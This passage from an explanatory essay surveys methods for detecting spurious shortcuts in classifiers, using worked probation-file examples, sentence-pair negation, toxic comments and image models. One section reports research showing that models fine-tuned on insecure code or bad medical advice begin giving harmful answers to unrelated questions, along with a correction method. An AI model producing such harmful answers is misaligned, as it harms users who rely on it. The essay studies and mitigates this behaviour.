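The last pattern has by far the strongest association, and the researchers cite it as proof that a strong correlation in the data need not become a shortcut. It is a poor example because the drop of 7.4 points is close to the one for negation but comes from only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation. The researchers calculate that a test this small would detect an effect of that size only 34% of the time. The fourth pattern is a better example because removing it from the same 78 pairs clearly affected BERT and had almost no effect on RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same training data.

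### A case note with a time in it

Suppose a classifier predicts rearrest from a case note on each of the 1,000 people in the probation file. North's software usually writes appointments in 24-hour time (14:30), while most officers in South type "2:30 pm". As before, only North checks the national database, so it finds more rearrests.

A language model that reads a batch of these notes might propose checking whether the client missed the first appointment and whether the note contains a 24-hour time. The software then counts the notes that meet each condition.

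| Test | If true: rearrested / not | If false: rearrested / not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed first appointment | 80 / 120 | 320 / 480 | 1.0 |
| Contains a 24-hour time | 240 / 260 | 160 / 340 | 2.0 |

The missed appointment does not pass, although the probation officer who had a theory about it would have expected it to. The 24-hour time passes and, like the form number, will probably pass again on held-out notes.

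Next, the software looks at people who were not rearrested. The classifier wrongly predicts rearrest for 104 of the 260 whose notes contain a 24-hour time (40%), but for 68 of the 340 others (20%). This suggests the classifier uses the time format but doesn't prove it, because North's notes may differ from South's in other ways. So a language model changes "14:30" to "2:30 pm" in 100 notes and changes nothing else. If the average predicted risk falls from 52% to 44%, the classifier is using the format of the time.

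If changing the time doesn't lower the risk, the classifier may still be recognising the office from other cues, such as North's abbreviations or headings. Cropping the COVID-19 X-rays failed to help for much the same reason.

Edits to case notes are also harder to check than edits to sentence pairs. A checker can reread an edited pair and work out whether the second sentence still contradicts the first, but nobody can work out from a case note whether the police arrested the person again. Changing the format of a time is obviously harmless, but removing a mention of heavy drinking changes the facts of the case, so a lower predicted risk would be reasonable.

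### What else an edit changes

Language models asked to change one property of a text often change others too. *RATE* (2024) has the model rewrite the text a second time to restore the original property, then compares the two rewrites. This cancels out many of the accidental changes, because both versions have been through the model.

A reviewer checked 100 of the edits that Ravuru and Srivastava's software had accepted. The right answer stayed the same for 45 of the 50 sentence pairs. In most of the other five, the edit had made the wording milder, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". Even a classifier with no shortcut should become less sure of a contradiction after such a change. If one edit in ten lowered the classifier's probability of a contradiction by 50 points, the average would fall by 5 points, and the researchers count anything above 3 points as a possible effect.

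*Compared to What?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the effect of an edit with the effect of harmless rewording. Ravuru and Srivastava instead compared the effects of their edits with zero. Reassuringly, when their software removed words such as "excellent" and "awful" from film reviews while preserving the reviewer's opinion, the classifier's probabilities moved by less than one point on average, so rewording doesn't always disturb a classifier much.

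An edit can also remove too little. In one of the researchers' examples, the second sentence says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows this style. GPT-4o rewrote it to say that the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The program's list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the program reported that the negation was gone. A classifier that responds to negation in general would still detect the negation, so the measured drop would be too small. The same edit removed three other patterns, so the researchers can't use the drop to work out how much each one mattered.

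Retraining provides separate evidence that the shortcuts are real. Discouraging BERT from using the nine patterns during training raised its accuracy on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words, from 52% to 65%. Guessing would score 50%.

### Is it better than counting words?

A method that takes much less work is to list the single words most strongly associated with each label. The researchers compared the two methods on about 269,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. Classifiers trained on such comments often treat the mere mention of a group, such as Muslims or gay people, as a sign of toxicity.

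The ten words at the top of the simple list were all insults. The automated search made 1,695 proposals and kept ten patterns, six of which contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities. Although the search had no access to the identity labels that people had added to the collection by hand, those six patterns together covered six of the eight labeled identities, all except "male" and "female".

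The researchers then used each method's patterns to retrain BERT, and measured its accuracy on the group of comments where it did worst.

| Source of the patterns | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 59.0% |
| Single words | 64.8% |
| Single words that passed the statistical checks | 68.2% |
| Language model's proposals without the checks | 65.1% |
| Full search | 71.8% |

An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups that people labelled by hand, so the software did about as well without that work. But the full search's advantage over single words depends on how the developer retrains the model. With another method, single words gave 69.3% and the full search 66.0%. On the sentence pairs, the full search again did better than the simpler methods, but the researchers ran those only once each, and the three runs of the full search varied a lot.

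### Smiling faces and black-and-white televisions

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for associations in vision-language models, which have no fixed task and therefore no labels. These models score how well a picture matches a piece of text, and developers use them for image search, among other things. The researchers have one model caption every picture in a collection and another extract the things each caption mentions, such as "smiling" or "brick wall". They then search the collection and compare how often each thing appears in the top results and in the whole collection.

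When researchers searched a collection of faces for "good", one model favoured smiling people. In the same model's top results for "person", the share of pictures captioned as showing an Asian woman was 18.7 percentage points higher than in the whole collection. The researchers repeated the search on a second collection, and 14 of the 15 associations they could compare went in the same direction.

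The captions contain mistakes, and the researchers argue that this doesn't affect the direction of a result. Suppose the captioning model mentions a smile in 60% of pictures that have one and in 10% of those that don't. Then

observed difference = (0.6 − 0.1) × true difference

and a true difference of 20 points appears as 10. This holds as long as the captioning model makes mistakes at the same rate in the top results as elsewhere. If it noticed 80% of the smiles in the top results and only 50% in other pictures, it would report a difference even if smiles were equally common in both. The two models may well have learned from similar pictures, so this could happen. The researchers did get similar results with other captioning models, which helps a little.

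Smiling may also go with something else that the search model ranks highly, such as good lighting. To avoid this problem, the researchers planted a pattern themselves. They took photographs of televisions, turned a random half of them black and white, and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was black and white, which would happen by chance about once in a million searches. Because the pictures were chosen at random, the model must have been responding to the missing colour or to something else that the conversion changed.

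### Graffiti on freight cars

A third method starts from the concepts inside a model. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a relative of the sparse autoencoder to estimate how strongly each concept in an image model feeds into later ones. They call the resulting network a concept circuit. To test these estimates, they disabled the ten concepts with the strongest links to each of 50 classes. The accuracy of one model, CLIP, fell from 60% to 22%, while disabling random concepts did not reduce accuracy.

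One search method flags a concept as spurious if it is strongly linked to a class but rarely appears in pictures of that class. The method combines three collections of pictures to make them less one-sided. In one model, it flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which an earlier study had also found.

The rule assumes that real evidence is usually present. That is true of the wheels on a freight car, but not of evidence that is rare and important. A written threat against a former partner might appear in only 1% of the files of people later arrested for violence, so the rule would wrongly flag it as a shortcut. The rule would also miss a shortcut that is almost always present, such as the railway tracks under a freight car.

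The researchers' best-known figure comes from a classifier that relied on the backgrounds of bird photographs. By disabling concepts related to the background, they raised its accuracy on water birds photographed on land from 48% to 71%. But they chose those concepts by comparing pictures they had already sorted by background, so the result shows that they could remove a known shortcut, not that they could find an unknown one.

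### Treating surprise as a warning

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for spurious correlations without having to name them in advance. They start from the strange earlier finding that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their explanation is that every training example carries the same malicious attitude as well as a coding lesson, and the model learns both.

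They assume that the attitude is the same in every example, that the task varies, and that the pretrained model doesn't expect the attitude and the task to go together. An unexpected attitude requires a large change to the weights. Suppose there are 100 examples covering ten kinds of security flaw, with ten examples of each. Each example pushes the weights 2 units towards its own kind of flaw and 1 unit towards malice. After training, the weights have moved 20 units towards each kind of flaw and 100 units towards malice, so malice is the strongest direction in the total change.

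The researchers fine-tune the model once with LoRA and extract this strongest direction from each table of weight changes, as two lists of numbers, u and v. Then they throw the fine-tuned model away and start again. At every training step they replace the planned change G with

G − (uᵀGv) × uvᵀ

where uᵀGv is the amount of the suspect direction in that step. The model keeps whatever it already knew along that direction, but fine-tuning can't add to it.

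| Training data | Side effect measured | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Harmful answers to other questions | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Bad medical advice | Harmful answers to other questions | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Mostly right-leaning posts about money | Rise in right-leaning answers on other topics | 13.7 points | 6.1 points |

The corrected coding model still wrote vulnerable code 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% without the correction. These are good results, but the researchers chose data that seemed to fit their assumptions, and they knew which side effect to measure.

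The assumption about surprise is the doubtful one for recidivism. A pretrained language model has been trained on much text that links crime with young men and poor neighbourhoods. If case notes contain the same associations, fine-tuning could learn them with little change to the weights, and the method would not block them. It might instead block a surprising but reliable pattern, such as the low rearrest rate of closely supervised parolees. If the task were simple enough, the strongest direction could also represent the task itself.

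### Patterns without a name

The search of sentence pairs can find only patterns that a short true-or-false program can express. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this rules out topic, style and other patterns that depend on meaning. They also ran the first three steps on pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer was marked as better. In one part of this data, none of 95 candidate patterns survived, and they couldn't tell whether the answers contained no surface patterns or only ones their programs couldn't express.

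Captions have similar gaps. If the captioning model never mentions the texture of the background, its detection rate is zero whether or not the texture is present, so the formula gives an observed difference of zero however large the true difference is. No caption would mention whatever reveals a patient's race in an X-ray. Concept circuits and the fine-tuning method can pick up something that has no name, but someone still has to work out what it is, as the online workers did with the altered mugshots.

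The search can also miss rare patterns. GPT-4o had to propose patterns that appeared in at least a few of the 40 texts in each batch. If one text in 1,000 has a pattern, the chance that any of the 125 batches contains two or more such texts is about 9%. Image networks have learned planted patterns from far fewer examples than that.

The model proposing patterns can also miss one that is easy to express. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the first three steps with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and eight of its ten final patterns matched GPT-4o's. This suggests that the search is repeatable, but it is weaker evidence against blind spots, because OpenAI made both models and they may share the same ones.

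Models from different companies may not be much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Neither study asked models to propose patterns, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a developer would gain more from adding a probation officer's suggestions, or a count of each word in the notes, than a third language model.

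### Who decides that a pattern is spurious?

The search of chatbot answers found that, in one part of the collection, the better answer was more likely to mention a Harry Potter house, with an odds ratio of 3.6. The researchers attributed this to the topics of the questions. They had no model to test at that stage, so the result describes the collection and doesn't show whether any chatbot has learned to favour such mentions.

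The software can't determine whether a model should use a pattern, even when the model does use it. The instructions to GPT-4o define a spurious pattern as one that is not logically necessary for the task. This works for sentence pairs, where logic determines the right answer. But nothing in a case file is logically necessary for rearrest, including a long criminal record, so GPT-4o would have to rely on its own judgment of what looks superficial.

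The toxic comments show how hard it is to decide which patterns are spurious. The pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing them lowered the predicted chance of toxicity by 67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava count this pattern as spurious, although insults are arguably a large part of what makes a comment toxic. They treat "awful" in a film review as legitimate evidence because the word is part of what makes the review negative.

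Bell and Wang suggest that the objection researchers raise to a pattern depends partly on their training and their lab's priorities. The choice of objection hardly matters for the metal marker in the chest X-rays, because the marker is irrelevant to pneumonia, doesn't help at a new hospital, could cause harm, and isn't something a doctor would use.

The choice does matter for a defendant's age. Age is relevant to reoffending and predicts rearrest in many places, and judges use it themselves, but a court may still consider it unfair to punish someone more harshly for being 19. Parent and colleagues say their method doesn't assess whether an association is harmful or appropriate in context, and they leave that judgment to people. For a risk score, those people should include the courts and legislators who decide what a sentence may depend on, as well as the developer who runs the search.
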